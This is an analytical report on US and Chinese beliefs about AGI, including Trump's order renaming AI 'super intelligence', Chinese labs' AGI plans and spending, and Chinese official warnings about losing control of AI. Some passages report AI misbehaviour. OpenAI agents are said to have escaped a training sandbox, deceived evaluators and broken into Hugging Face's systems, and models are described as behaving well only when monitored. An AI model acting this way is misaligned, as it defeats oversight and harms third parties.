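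Trump announced in the same UN speech that American documents would call AI "super intelligence", as Stan (2026) reported in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*. A week later, on 29 September, he signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which required agencies to use the name, or "SI" for short, in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Agencies didn't have to rewrite older rules and contracts. Trump later described people who still said "artificial intelligence" as "the enemy".

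This change in language may not reflect a large change of belief. In August 2025 Trump's advisers were mocking predictions of superintelligence, and 13 months later the president announced its arrival in an official document. But the order doesn't set a new threshold. It defines Super Intelligence as whatever existing law already calls artificial intelligence, which is any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set. Spam filters and film recommendation software both meet that definition.

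The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the order changes the government's vocabulary but not the scope of federal law. Kratsios had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition, which Congress would still have to pass. A definition that separated superintelligence from ordinary AI would be better evidence of what officials expect, because they would have to decide what a machine must be able to do to count as superintelligence.

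Trump's stated reasons for the new name were mainly about the word "artificial", which he told the UN made the technology sound fake, and had little to do with machines overtaking people. He had made a similar complaint when he launched the Action Plan in July 2025, and suggested "genius" instead. In September 2026 he asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to the first, and that the order mentions no other consultation. Because Trump put the name to a poll on branding, it is unlikely to reflect a government conclusion that superintelligence was near.

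Marketing better explains the name change. Politico's report, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), describes the order as an effort to rebrand the technology while others were calling for limits on it. The change also took little work. By the end of October the White House had replaced "AI" throughout AI.gov, where the term had appeared 45 times at the start of the month, according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026). Other agencies were less thorough. When the Department of Energy announced awards for "Super Intelligence" research in December, half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names.

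The order has one passage about what AI can do. Trump wrote that today's best systems can do far more than people imagined when they coined the term "artificial intelligence", and that these systems increasingly "amplify human ingenuity". This suggests he thinks AI matters a great deal and is improving quickly. But he was describing a tool that helps Americans do science and medicine, which is close to how the State Council describes AI in its own plan.

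The new name makes American beliefs harder to study. In November Trump said on *60 Minutes* that Xi was "all in to SI, as I call it". Anyone who missed the renaming could think Trump was saying that China was racing to superintelligence, when he may only have meant that Xi likes AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order also applies the term to the past, referring to the Biden administration's "SI policies", a phrase Biden's officials never used. The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed at their summit that both governments would use the term, but such an agreement wouldn't mean that they expected the same thing.

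Some American politicians still use the word in its older sense, which is narrower than the order's definition, under which even spam filters would count. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, said that Congress would use "SI" only for a large language model that had reached superintelligence or come close. In the same week, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence.

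### The White House Accord

On the day he signed the order, Trump also secured voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six companies joined: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", which meant no court could enforce them. On 4 October, with the accord's text still unpublished, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to bring together officials from intelligence, consumer protection, defence research and government personnel.

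By early December, according to Giella, a Super Intelligence Task Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, had issued guidance on AI compliance. So within three months of calling safety concerns a hoax, Trump had praised a pact on self-regulation and had officials working on compliance.

Neither step amounts to the slowdown Amodei had asked for. The Accord does not appear to require a company to delay a model or train a smaller one, which is probably why Huang and Zuckerberg could join.

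The Accord is still slightly better evidence than the new name that the administration was worried, because the companies promised to regulate themselves. But most of the burden falls on them, and the administration gave up very little. Leaders at four of the six companies had already called for a slower pace. The administration could have wanted the Accord because it feared loss of control, because voters were frightened, or because it preferred a voluntary scheme to one that Congress or California might impose.

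### "Too super"

Trump's own remarks softened in the autumn. In mid-October he said that AI could sometimes become "too super" and that this was something to watch, the Russian state outlet RT reported. He later told *60 Minutes* that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the country in "a deep second position". On 4 December he again said that AI "might be too super" at times and called for a little care, Giella reported.

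Trump's remark was a play on words, so it shouldn't be given too much weight. He was explaining why he liked his new name for AI, and he didn't mention AGI, loss of control or any particular danger. But he said it at least twice, seven weeks apart, which makes a slip of the tongue less likely. In September he had treated the idea that AI might be dangerous as an invention of his opponents, and by December he was willing to say that a machine could be too capable. This is a small change in his beliefs about danger, and the Accord is slight further evidence of it.

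### Which beliefs moved

An opinion piece in The Western Journal argued that the White House and the Politburo have more in common than either would like, because neither believes in superintelligence. If so, the two governments have converged through shared disbelief. This describes Washington well in late 2025. Washington had moved more than Beijing, abandoning the near dates for AGI that some of Biden's advisers took seriously. It had also sold chips that a government expecting AGI soon would have had strong reasons to keep.

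The description fits 2026 less well. Officials talked about AI with much more urgency after Mythos, though none of the main statements gave a date for AGI. Officials also disagreed about how much was at stake. Bessent talked as if second place would be fatal, while the Action Plan and the chip sales reflected a view of AI as a very large export industry in which the United States wanted the biggest share. Both sides wanted to win, so the administration could use the word "race" without deciding what the United States would gain by winning.

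The US and Chinese governments at first moved further apart on the dangers of AI. In April 2025 Xi warned the Politburo of "unprecedented" risks, while American officials were promising to worry less about safety. The Accord and Trump's later remarks narrowed that gap slightly. The two governments did not similarly converge on who would reach AGI first, since Bessent grew more confident in public that the United States was ahead and regarded that lead as the reason China was willing to talk at all.

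A restraint deal would depend on Trump more than on any of his officials, and his view is the hardest to establish. He has never said publicly when he expects AI to match human abilities, and the term he prefers for the technology is now broad enough to include both spam filters and Mythos. His most consistent belief, from the DeepSeek shock of January 2025 to the *60 Minutes* interview, is that the United States must not come second.

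## What Chinese AI companies and researchers expect, and what they spend

Chinese politicians rarely mention AGI, but the heads of Chinese AI companies mention it often. Using the word is only weak evidence of what they expect. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai whose running joke is that it is "all about bubbles". Company heads' statements are better evidence when they explain how they expect AGI to arrive, and better still when the company has given something up to pursue it.

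### Liang Wenfeng's talk to investors

In May 2026 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, met online for four hours with investors in the company's first outside funding round, which raised about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion). A purported transcript spread across the Chinese internet in July, and The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* translates part of it. Liang has not confirmed the transcript, but it is probably close to what he said, because Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, report that DeepSeek suspended a second funding round partly over his frustration with online accounts of his remarks. They also report that he told investors in at least one meeting that the company was pursuing AGI.

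According to the transcript, Liang wants each DeepSeek model to be useful to DeepSeek first, so that it helps the company build the next one faster. He called this the fastest route to AGI and said "we need AI to help us build AGI". He didn't expect AGI to arrive at a single moment, but he thought progress might become non-linear as AI sped up research. He saw no limit yet to what larger language models could do. Most of these views are similar to those of American labs.

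Liang was less definite about timing. When an investor asked for a timeline, he talked about how many approaches there were and gave no date. He thinks AI has to learn continually before it can reach general intelligence. Today's language models learn during training and then mostly stop, so an agent that spends a week on a company's accounts doesn't get better at accounting the way a new employee would. Liang expected general intelligence to follow easily once someone solved continual learning, but he said nobody had found a method that worked.

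He also put up 40% of the funding round himself, or about 20 billion yuan. An investment that large suggests he believes in AGI, but it would also make sense if he didn't. Bloomberg's estimate of his fortune rose from $16.7 billion to $36 billion after the round, and he told investors that if technical progress stopped, DeepSeek could support itself by selling access to its models.

Liang's treatment of DeepSeek's products is better evidence. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that the company considered shutting down its consumer products in 2025, and that it left many products unimproved to keep people working on what Liang calls the "main quest". This suggests that winning customers was not his main goal.

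### Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and Tencent

Alibaba cares about AGI, although foreign observers often treat DeepSeek as the only Chinese company that does. Alibaba is the best counterexample because it is a large, established business. On 24 September 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told its annual conference in Hangzhou that AGI "now appears inevitable" and that superintelligence would follow. Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* gives the speech in full. Wu described three stages, in which AI first learns from what people have written, then acts for them by using software and devices, and finally improves itself. He thought the world was in the second.

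*AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (2025), by a writer who watched the speech, calls it the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted superintelligence. The writer had previously seen a "faith gap" in China, where technologists constantly used the term AGI without believing in it. Wu was also taking a small political risk, because Alibaba's leaders had avoided grand predictions since 2020, when its founder, Jack Ma, criticized regulators and a record share offering by its affiliate Ant collapsed soon afterwards.

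But Wu had a commercial interest in promoting AI, since Alibaba rents out computing power. He predicted that only five or six companies in the world would be able to run the giant clouds that AI needs. Earlier in 2025, according to ChinaTalk, he had made the commercial case more plainly, arguing that AGI would create the world's largest industry because wages make up half of the world's GDP. He may well believe this, but the head of a cloud company could give much the same speech even if he thought AGI was thirty years away.

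There is less evidence about Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. By early 2025 its chief executive, Yang Zhilin, had called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". He was saying what was worth working on for ten years, not that he expected to achieve AGI by then. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson in September 2026 that the company still describes its goals as AGI and globalization.

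On 11 July 2026 Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, whose Chinese name is Zhipu, told staff in a memo that the company would put AGI ahead of short-term sales. "Anything short of the summit is failure," he wrote, according to The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan*. One of the four parts of the company's plan is "fully self-training" AI, in which AI systems create new knowledge by playing against one another. Go programs became better than any human this way, because the rules of Go determine who has won. Most research has no such rules for judging results, so it is much harder to train a system on it without human judges.

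Tang's plan also covers safety. TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026) says the memo singled out mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its decisions. Sticking to the plan would cost Z.ai sales, and its public shareholders may object, though some of them may have bought the shares because Tang promises AGI.

Tencent, which runs WeChat, seems more cautious. In December 2025 it made Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, its chief AI scientist, reporting directly to the president, according to Caixin's *Tencent Bets Its AI Future on 28-Year-Old From OpenAI* (2026). At Tencent's cloud conference on 5 June 2026, Yao said he wanted to build a long-term organization in China based on AGI. But Caijing's *腾讯首席AI科学家姚顺雨：AI将走向多元而非单一路径* (2026) reports that he wanted a balance between basic models, products and new research directions. He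 also thought a relatively small model that could match a large one might be worth more in China today. He would probably want a less balanced organization if he expected one decisive breakthrough soon.

None of the five gave a date for AGI in these remarks. By contrast, Sam Altman has set 2028 as OpenAI's target for AI that can build its own successor. Chinese company heads may expect AGI later than he does, or they may see no benefit in announcing a deadline they could miss.

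### The route through robots

Predicted dates for AGI would be hard to compare because many Chinese researchers mean something different by AGI than US researchers do. In her ChinaTalk essay on self-improvement, written after the March 2026 five-year plan, Qian finds that they expect AGI to learn from the physical world.

Her clearest description of the process comes from Zhang Peng, Z.ai's chief executive. Engineers first build a "brain" that can handle language and images. It uses a world model to predict what will happen if the system acts, for example that a glass will fall if a robot pushes it off a table. The system then acts through a body, sees what happened, and changes itself to do better next time. Zhang calls this cycle a closed loop.

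The main argument for this route is about data. In his Hangzhou speech, Wu observed that AI had improved fastest in writing, mathematics and programming, where people had already put everything they knew into text. AI learns about most of the physical world only through human summaries. Wu gave the example of a car company that plans next year's model from customer surveys. He thought an AI with access to all the data from the company's cars could design a far better car.

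Some scientists make the stronger claim that real intelligence can develop only in something that perceives the world and acts on it. One is Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, who began studying AI in robots in the 1980s.

If they are right, AGI will take longer. A lab with enough chips can have thousands of copies of a model try a programming problem at once and check the answers within minutes. A robot learning to fit a car door can work only as fast as its arms move, and a thousand simultaneous attempts require a thousand robots.

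Two forecasters can therefore give dates for AGI a decade apart without disagreeing about how fast AI will improve. Suppose an American programmer expects AGI in 2029 and a Chinese roboticist expects it in 2040. The programmer means AI that can do office work and research, while the roboticist means a machine that can also cook dinner and lay bricks. Both might expect AI to do most office work by 2029. This report's definition of AGI covers only cognitive work, so the roboticist's date would not be a forecast of AGI in that sense.

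Qian acknowledges that Chinese researchers don't all agree on this route. DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese lab, plans to work in nearly the opposite order. According to ChinaTalk's account of the leaked minutes, Liang called world models "irrelevant" to reaching higher levels of intelligence. He expected DeepSeek to work on robots eventually, but only after AI could improve itself and help solve the problem.

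Chinese labs also do work that Americans would call recursive self-improvement, but the labs don't use the term. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed lab, reported that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. The institute presented this work as serving the government's targets for AI adoption. Qian doesn't think such labs are hiding anything.

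During 2026, more Chinese researchers began using American terms or close equivalents. In March, Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's AI models, told a state-backed technology forum in Beijing that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year (Chow, *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, 2026). In September, 35 Chinese researchers set out five levels of self-improving AI (The Rundown AI, *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors*, 2026). They came from leading universities and technology companies and called their report *The Last AI Built by Humans* (CNA, *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, 2026). In November, Tang Jie described recursive self-improvement as a critical path to AGI that also creates new risks for human oversight (Li, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*, 2026).

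This is the best evidence that American and Chinese labs have come to think more alike. Both increasingly expect AI to reach AGI by doing AI research, which could happen quickly. But the evidence is still mostly what people have said, rather than what they have done. Anthropic had announced in June that it was getting closer to recursive self-improvement, and Chinese researchers follow American labs closely, so some of them may have picked up a fashionable term. A list of five levels also isn't a forecast of when anyone will reach the fifth.

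### Whether Chinese researchers ever expected AGI later

In the best-known survey, Chinese researchers expected AGI sooner than Americans did, though people often assume they have always thought it was further off. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences the year before, and 352 researchers (21%) replied. The respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Those from Asia gave a 50% chance of this within 30 years, and those from North America gave a 50% chance within 74 years. The median was 28 years for China (about 2044) and 76 years for the United States (about 2092).

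The researchers sorted people by where they took their first degree, so a Tsinghua graduate working in California counted as Chinese. Many of the Asian respondents were studying or working outside Asia. The survey reached only people who published at international conferences, and Grace and colleagues had only a few hundred replies to divide by country, so the groups were small. The survey is therefore weak evidence that people working in China expected AGI decades sooner than Americans, but it does count against the idea that they expected it later.

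Grace and colleagues ran a much larger survey in 2023, with 2,778 respondents who had published in six leading venues. Respondents' combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. That forecast combines all countries, so it can't show whether the gap between Chinese and American researchers had changed.

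The 2023 survey showed how much the wording of a question matters. When the researchers asked when AI would be able to fully automate every *occupation*, the date for a 50% chance was 2116, 69 years later than when they asked about AI doing every task better than people. Yet a machine that can do every task better than people should be able to do every job. The difference between the two dates is larger than the national gap in 2016. A survey that used the word AGI without defining it could easily find a difference between China and the United States that came entirely from what people thought the word meant.

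Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Sun Kang asked roughly a thousand people in China, mostly students and scholars, about "strong AI", a near-synonym for AGI. Most respondents thought humans could build it. But the survey had no American comparison group, and many respondents were not AI researchers.

Other evidence suggests more scepticism in China. In 2023, Zhu Songchun commented on experts who had recently thought AGI unreachable. A reader of ChinaTalk's 2025 debate, who had taken part in unofficial US-China AI talks, commented that he had met more sceptics than believers there. Both accounts are impressions, and people who attend such talks are not typical researchers.

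All of these surveys predate the reasoning models and AI agents of the past two years, so they are poor guides to current expectations. But they cast doubt on the idea that Chinese researchers initially expected AGI later than American researchers did and have since moved to similar dates.

### Money and chips

Chinese companies spend less than American ones, though one might expect similar spending if they took AGI as seriously as their leaders say. Alibaba's three-year, $52 billion plan was the largest ever AI infrastructure investment by a private Chinese company. According to ChinaTalk's figures, Google spent about the same amount in 2024 alone, and Amazon and Microsoft each spent about 50% more. American spending has since risen much further.

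The smaller AI companies had even less. By early 2025, Moonshot had received about $1 billion from Alibaba, while Microsoft had put $14 billion into OpenAI. Apart from DeepSeek, which had no outside investors, no leading Chinese start-up was worth more than $3.3 billion.

There is a similar gap in computing capacity. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

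A company may build small data centres because it doubts AGI or because it can't get chips. How it behaves when chips are available helps show which. According to ChinaTalk, Liang told investors that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, and had sold more to larger internet companies. A supplier has to allocate its products when customers want more than it can make. Liang also said that DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", which suggests that it was willing to take legal and political risks to get more. Both remarks suggest that chips were scarce, although companies would also want more of them to run chatbots and shopping apps.

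Comparing a company's spending with its own past spending is a fairer test. Alibaba's three-year plan was larger than its capital spending over the previous ten years, so its managers clearly think AI will matter a great deal. But Wu told the Hangzhou conference that he expected the energy use of Alibaba's data centres to grow tenfold between 2022 and 2032, or about 26% a year. Computing power would grow faster than energy use because chips get more efficient, but the forecast still looks more like a plan for a booming cloud business than one for superintelligence within a few years.

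Investors have changed more than the spending totals suggest. Liang used to complain that Chinese investors wanted quick profits and avoided real innovation. In 2026 they valued DeepSeek at roughly $50 billion, even though its managers had told them that research would come before sales. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* reports the same priority, citing the state-owned outlet Yicai. Investors no longer seem to regard the pursuit of AGI as a reason to stay away, though they don't have to believe in it themselves. DeepSeek was preparing to list its shares, so they could sell at a profit long before anyone built AGI.

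Scarce chips may also affect what people believe. Qian suggests that Chinese companies have a strong incentive to favour theories of AGI in which computing power isn't decisive. If AGI has to come through robots, China's factories become an advantage and its engineers have time to make better chips. Americans have plenty of chips and fewer factories, so they have the opposite incentive. It is therefore hard to infer beliefs from spending, because the chip shortage that limits Chinese spending may also have persuaded some people that they don't need to spend more. These incentives also let people in each country believe that the race depends on their own country's strengths, which would push their views on who will get AGI first further apart.

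### Believers and fast followers

Chorzempa told Thompson that he was "an outlier" in thinking that Chinese companies take AGI and recursive self-improvement more seriously than most people believe. He pointed to the stated goals of DeepSeek and Moonshot, and to other labs that talk about self-improvement when they report earnings. He also said that Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers, companies that let a leader find out what works and then quickly do the same thing more cheaply.

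A company can be convinced that AGI is coming and still expect an American lab to build it first. Liang seems to hold this view. He told investors that China lagged persistently behind the United States in AI, according to Chinese reports that Fan and Li cite. ChinaTalk reads him as expecting the Americans to keep their lead for now while China makes AI cheap for the rest of the world.

Following makes sense only if coming second is acceptable, and Liang thinks it is. He told investors that the gap between AI companies came down to "time and cost", and that no company would be able to keep most of the profits. Like the Americans who say that the first country to reach AGI will dominate for good, he thinks AGI is the most important thing to work on. His main disagreement with them is about what the winner gets.

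Liang also expects AI to speed up AI research, which weakens his position because a lab a few months behind could then fall much further behind in ability. The two views are consistent if followers can keep copying the leader's methods. That has worked so far, but it may stop working if American labs publish less or keep their best models to themselves.

Chorzempa thinks Chinese labs are also relying on American ones for safety. He says they expect the Americans to deal with the hard problems of keeping AI secure and making it do what people want, and hope to use the solutions. According to ChinaTalk, the dangers of AGI never came up in Liang's four-hour meeting, and this reliance may be why. Anthropic was meanwhile calling for the world to have the option of a temporary pause. Tang's plan for Z.ai is an exception, but Chinese and American companies appear to differ more about the dangers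 of AGI than about how much it matters.

Chorzempa is right about DeepSeek and probably right about Z.ai, since both have put AGI research ahead of sales. The evidence for Alibaba is more ambiguous, and the evidence for Moonshot is mainly its stated goal. The heads of DeepSeek and Moonshot were already talking about AGI by early 2025, but it is newer for a company as large as Alibaba to do so.

### How much of this reaches China's leaders

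Scientists who expect AGI have access to the leadership. Qian's most direct example is Zheng Nanning, who lectured the Politburo in April 2025. Zheng thinks of AGI as a machine that can perceive, act in and adapt to the physical and social world. Three months after the lecture, he told a major AI conference that AI systems should break a goal into tasks, act, and use the results to improve their own behaviour. He may have told the Politburo some of this, but if so, Xi didn't repeat it in the official account of the session, which doesn't mention AGI.

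The government has also invested in DeepSeek. The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, one of Beijing's main vehicles for backing AI, took part in the company's first funding round. Liang reportedly told investors that the government "won't give me a single cent", but ChinaTalk interprets this as reassurance that he would run the company responsibly. The fund's managers may have invested because they believed in AGI, but DeepSeek's status as China's most famous AI company or the state's desire for some influence over it would be enough to explain the investment.

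The officials who meet these scientists seem to leave thinking about how factories can use AI. On 8 October 2026 Huang Kunming, Guangdong's Party secretary and a Politburo member, visited Tencent's headquarters for a meeting that included Yao Shunyu. According to ChinaTechNews' *Guangdong Bets Big on Industrial AI* (2026), provincial officials were concentrating on using Guangdong's manufacturers as a testing ground for AI. Guangdong has the largest economy of any Chinese province, so one would expect its Party secretary to care about this.

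Chinese leaders also hear from people who think AGI is a distraction. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, says China should use AI to solve practical problems, and that Americans are pursuing AGI to answer philosophical questions about human existence. Huawei makes the chips that every Chinese AI company needs, and it had one of the best seats when Xi met business leaders in February 2025. Ren's opinion probably influences Chinese leaders more than Liang's does. Gong Ke, who heads an institute on China's AI strategy, thinks getting AI to everyone matters more than the "grand narrative" of AGI.

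Researchers who disagree with Ren have reason to play down their disagreement. Qian describes state-backed labs that justify AGI research by presenting it as part of AI Plus, and academics who write reports on what AGI could do for manufacturing and public data. This helps them get funding, but it also means that officials learn about AGI mainly as another way to reach their existing goals. Liang and Tang seem to consider AGI about as important as American company heads do, but Chinese scientists who want state support have more to gain by describing it as a way to improve factories.

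## Chinese official warnings about losing control of AI in 2026

Xi warned the Politburo of "unprecedented" risks from AI in April 2025 but didn't name any. In 2026 Chinese officials and Party writers became more specific, though they didn't all mean the same thing by "control". In July Xi called for measures to prevent loss of control. In September his security minister listed six dangers of AI, and in November the Party's theory journal printed a warning that AI might threaten human survival.

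### Xi's speech in Shanghai

On 17 July 2026 Xi gave the opening speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the first he had attended in person. Outsiders know his earlier major remarks on AI mostly from summaries of Politburo sessions, but the government published this speech in full. It is therefore the best public evidence of what he thinks about AI, or at least of what he wants others to believe he thinks.

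In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, then asked, "How to get along with thinking machines?" He called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control". He had given the Politburo much the same list in 2025. He also asked governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

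In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative (*全球人工智能治理倡议*), Beijing had already called for AI to become safer, more reliable and more controllable. But "controllable" can refer in Chinese policy to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology, notes Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. "Loss of control" (*shikong*) is more specific, and she thinks Xi probably meant AI systems going wrong. She knows of no earlier time he used the phrase about AI in particular, though he gave a warning in January at a Politburo session on future technologies in general.

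Xi also distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks. An inherent risk presumably comes from the system itself, such as a model that behaves unpredictably, and a secondary one from its effects on society, such as unemployment. Arcesati thinks the distinction might reflect concern about flaws in how companies design models, but she doubts that it reflects concern about alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match what people want. The day before the speech, the Party's top theory journal published an essay that described human control more broadly, to include preserving people's judgment and power. A society could lose control in that sense even if its machines always obeyed, because people might stop thinking for themselves.

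Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, another contributor, was struck by how prominent the passage on risk was. Chinese leaders used to leave safety until the end of their remarks, but Xi had also discussed it at some length a few days earlier, at a national science conference. Lu thinks officials saw the dangers of the most capable models as remote while Chinese models were far behind. In her view, as those models approached the frontier, officials had more reason to worry and more to gain from looking responsible. She doesn't claim to know which motive was stronger. She points out that China still puts only modest requirements on the underlying models and mainly regulates their uses.

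Xi's decision to keep promoting open-source AI, at least for now, suggests that his worry had limits. Once a company publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them, so a leader who thought the next model might escape human control would have a strong reason to stop the practice. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China notes that the risks of open release grow as models become more powerful, but she thinks Xi also sees a rare chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. She expects stricter testing of models before release, which would be better evidence of concern than the speech.

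Right after the sentence on human control, Xi called on countries to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI". Chinese officials generally use this phrase to complain about American export controls. But Xi's government also cites security when doing so serves its interests, and three months later it proposed export controls of its own. His objection is better understood as opposition to restrictions that hurt China than as opposition to mixing AI with national security.

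### Chen Yixin and the threats to Party rule

Chen Yixin, who runs the Ministry of State Security, which is responsible for China's intelligence services and secret police, had no such objection to treating AI as a security matter. On 13 September he published an essay in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. It appeared the day after Amodei's call for a global slowdown, probably too soon to be a reply.

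Chen put political threats first on his list of six risks. He wrote that AI was "directly threatening our political security, institutional security, and ideological security" (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). He accused hostile forces of using it to invent political rumours and stir up confrontation, cheaply and in large quantities. The danger was that someone could produce thousands of convincing, slightly varied posts that seemed to come from ordinary citizens, faster than censors could deal with them.

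Chen was also worried about hacking. He named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in finding software flaws and writing malicious programs. He didn't accuse anyone of having used either model against China, but his worry was concrete, and the American officials who had called in the big banks over Mythos shared it.

In her Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke says the essay doesn't mention human extinction. She thinks Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, similarly argues that the Party fears above all for its hold on politics. He observes that Chinese leaders and company heads said little about runaway AI when their American and European counterparts were talking about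 it constantly.

Chen was mainly worried that the Party would lose control of the public, while Amodei was worried that no one would be able to control AI systems. A government could address much of Chen's problem by censoring what chatbots write and requiring labels on AI-generated video, without limiting how capable the models become or reaching an agreement with the United States about such limits.

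In Cowhig's translation of the essay, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, Chen still calls for a leap in China's overall AI capabilities. He describes AI as a new arena of rivalry between major powers, and treats innovation as the main driving force and security as a baseline. His essay is good evidence that the Party fears AI as a political weapon, but weaker evidence of what Xi thinks about loss of control, because a security minister can be expected to emphasize subversion and hacking.

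### The sentence in *Qiushi*

The strongest warning came two months later, in the second November issue of *Qiushi*. Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance", 2026) described deepfakes of politicians, attacks on cities' water and power systems, and military AI that could escalate a conflict by mistake. It then said, in translation, that "even more alarming, frontier models already show signs of slipping free of human constraints". It added that during an "intelligence explosion" (*zhineng baofa*), AI "may develop goals at odds with human expectations", and that there may even be "major safety risks that threaten human survival".

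This is close to how many American AI researchers describe the danger. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean recursive self-improvement so fast that AI soon far exceeds human ability. People might be unable to correct the resulting system if it had a goal they didn't intend. Qing Yuan connects the explosion first with unintended goals and then with human survival.

jacquesthibs reports that some Chinese readers take *zhineng baofa* more loosely, as an "intelligence burst". *Baofa* can describe a volcano erupting, an epidemic breaking out or an industry suddenly booming. The more literal word for an explosion is *baozha*. On the looser reading, Qing Yuan might have meant only the current rapid progress of AI.

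The rest of the article favours the stronger reading. Qing Yuan describes AI as a technology that can improve itself through repeated cycles, and sees signs of "continuous self-evolution" in the most advanced agents. This suggests that the term probably means more than rapid industry growth. But the claims about unintended goals and human survival are the same in either translation. The looser reading even makes the danger more immediate, since the boom has already started while a true intelligence explosion may be years away.

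Sheehan judged that no outlet so authoritative had printed stronger language on existential risk. This is easy to accept, because the sentence goes further than even Xi's speech, which Qing Yuan quotes at length and uses as the basis for most of the recommendations. Xi talked about forestalling loss of control but not about human survival. Party writers usually stay close to the leader's words, so the editors of *Qiushi* must at least have thought the addition acceptable. They stood by it on 27 November, when *Qiushi*'s website reprinted the part of the article that contains the sentence.

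It is much less clear whether the article signals a change of policy or just the journal's own view. *Qiushi* gives no job or institution for Qing Yuan, so the name may be a pen name, and outsiders can't tell which officials, if any, the writer speaks for. Only one sentence of the long article is about the survival of humanity, and a new doctrine on that subject would probably get more space.

The recommendations are a better reason for doubt. Qing Yuan calls for better tools to detect risks, red lines, and rules flexible enough to leave companies room to experiment, but doesn't call for anyone to slow down. Because the major powers don't trust one another, the article advises starting with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. These are sensible places to build trust, but they have almost nothing to do with an AI that develops its own goals.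 Someone who thought that danger was close would probably want to discuss it first.

### AI as a production tool

Other Party and official outlets also published a much calmer view. In June, the Party journal *Hongqi Wengao* carried *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (Yang, 2026), an article by Yang Jianlei, a computer scientist at Beihang University. Yang calls AI a new "production tool" and says it has no consciousness, values or moral responsibility of its own. He dismisses both the panic about machines replacing people and the belief that algorithms can solve everything, and warns that these misunderstandings could lead to strategic mistakes. A September essay, *从技术变革到全球治理* (Zhou Li, 2026), likewise describes AI as "first of all" an advanced tool that people created, and an important force for raising productivity.

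In Marxist theory, tools of production show how far an economy has developed, so Yang is praising AI by calling it one. The description also reassures readers that people remain in charge, because a tool has no goals of its own.

Yang is right that today's AI need not be conscious, but that doesn't make it safe. An AI agent with no feelings or wishes can still pursue the goal its makers set in a way they would have forbidden. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents got out of their restricted environment during cybersecurity training, deceived the people evaluating them and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, though no person had told them to.

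Chinese officials can also call AI a tool and demand human control over it, as Xi did in a single paragraph. The disagreement is over whether AI could stop being a tool. Yang thinks it is a category error to treat AI as an independent being, while Qing Yuan thinks frontier models are already beginning to escape their constraints. The Party's journals published both views within five months, so neither is a line that every writer has to follow.

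A third view appeared in November in the *Guangming Daily*, a national Party newspaper. Fan Yaolin (2026), a researcher at a centre under the industry ministry, welcomes AGI in *我们需要什么样的通用人工智能* on condition that people can observe it, trace its actions and restrain it after release. He doubts that companies can build a powerful system first and add guardrails later, because models may behave well when they detect monitoring, and models that habitually exploit flaws in training could come to exploit the supervision itself. These are standard worries among alignment researchers. Fan wrote under his own name, but his article shows that technical arguments about loss of control had reached at least one institute close to the government.

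### What state media will print

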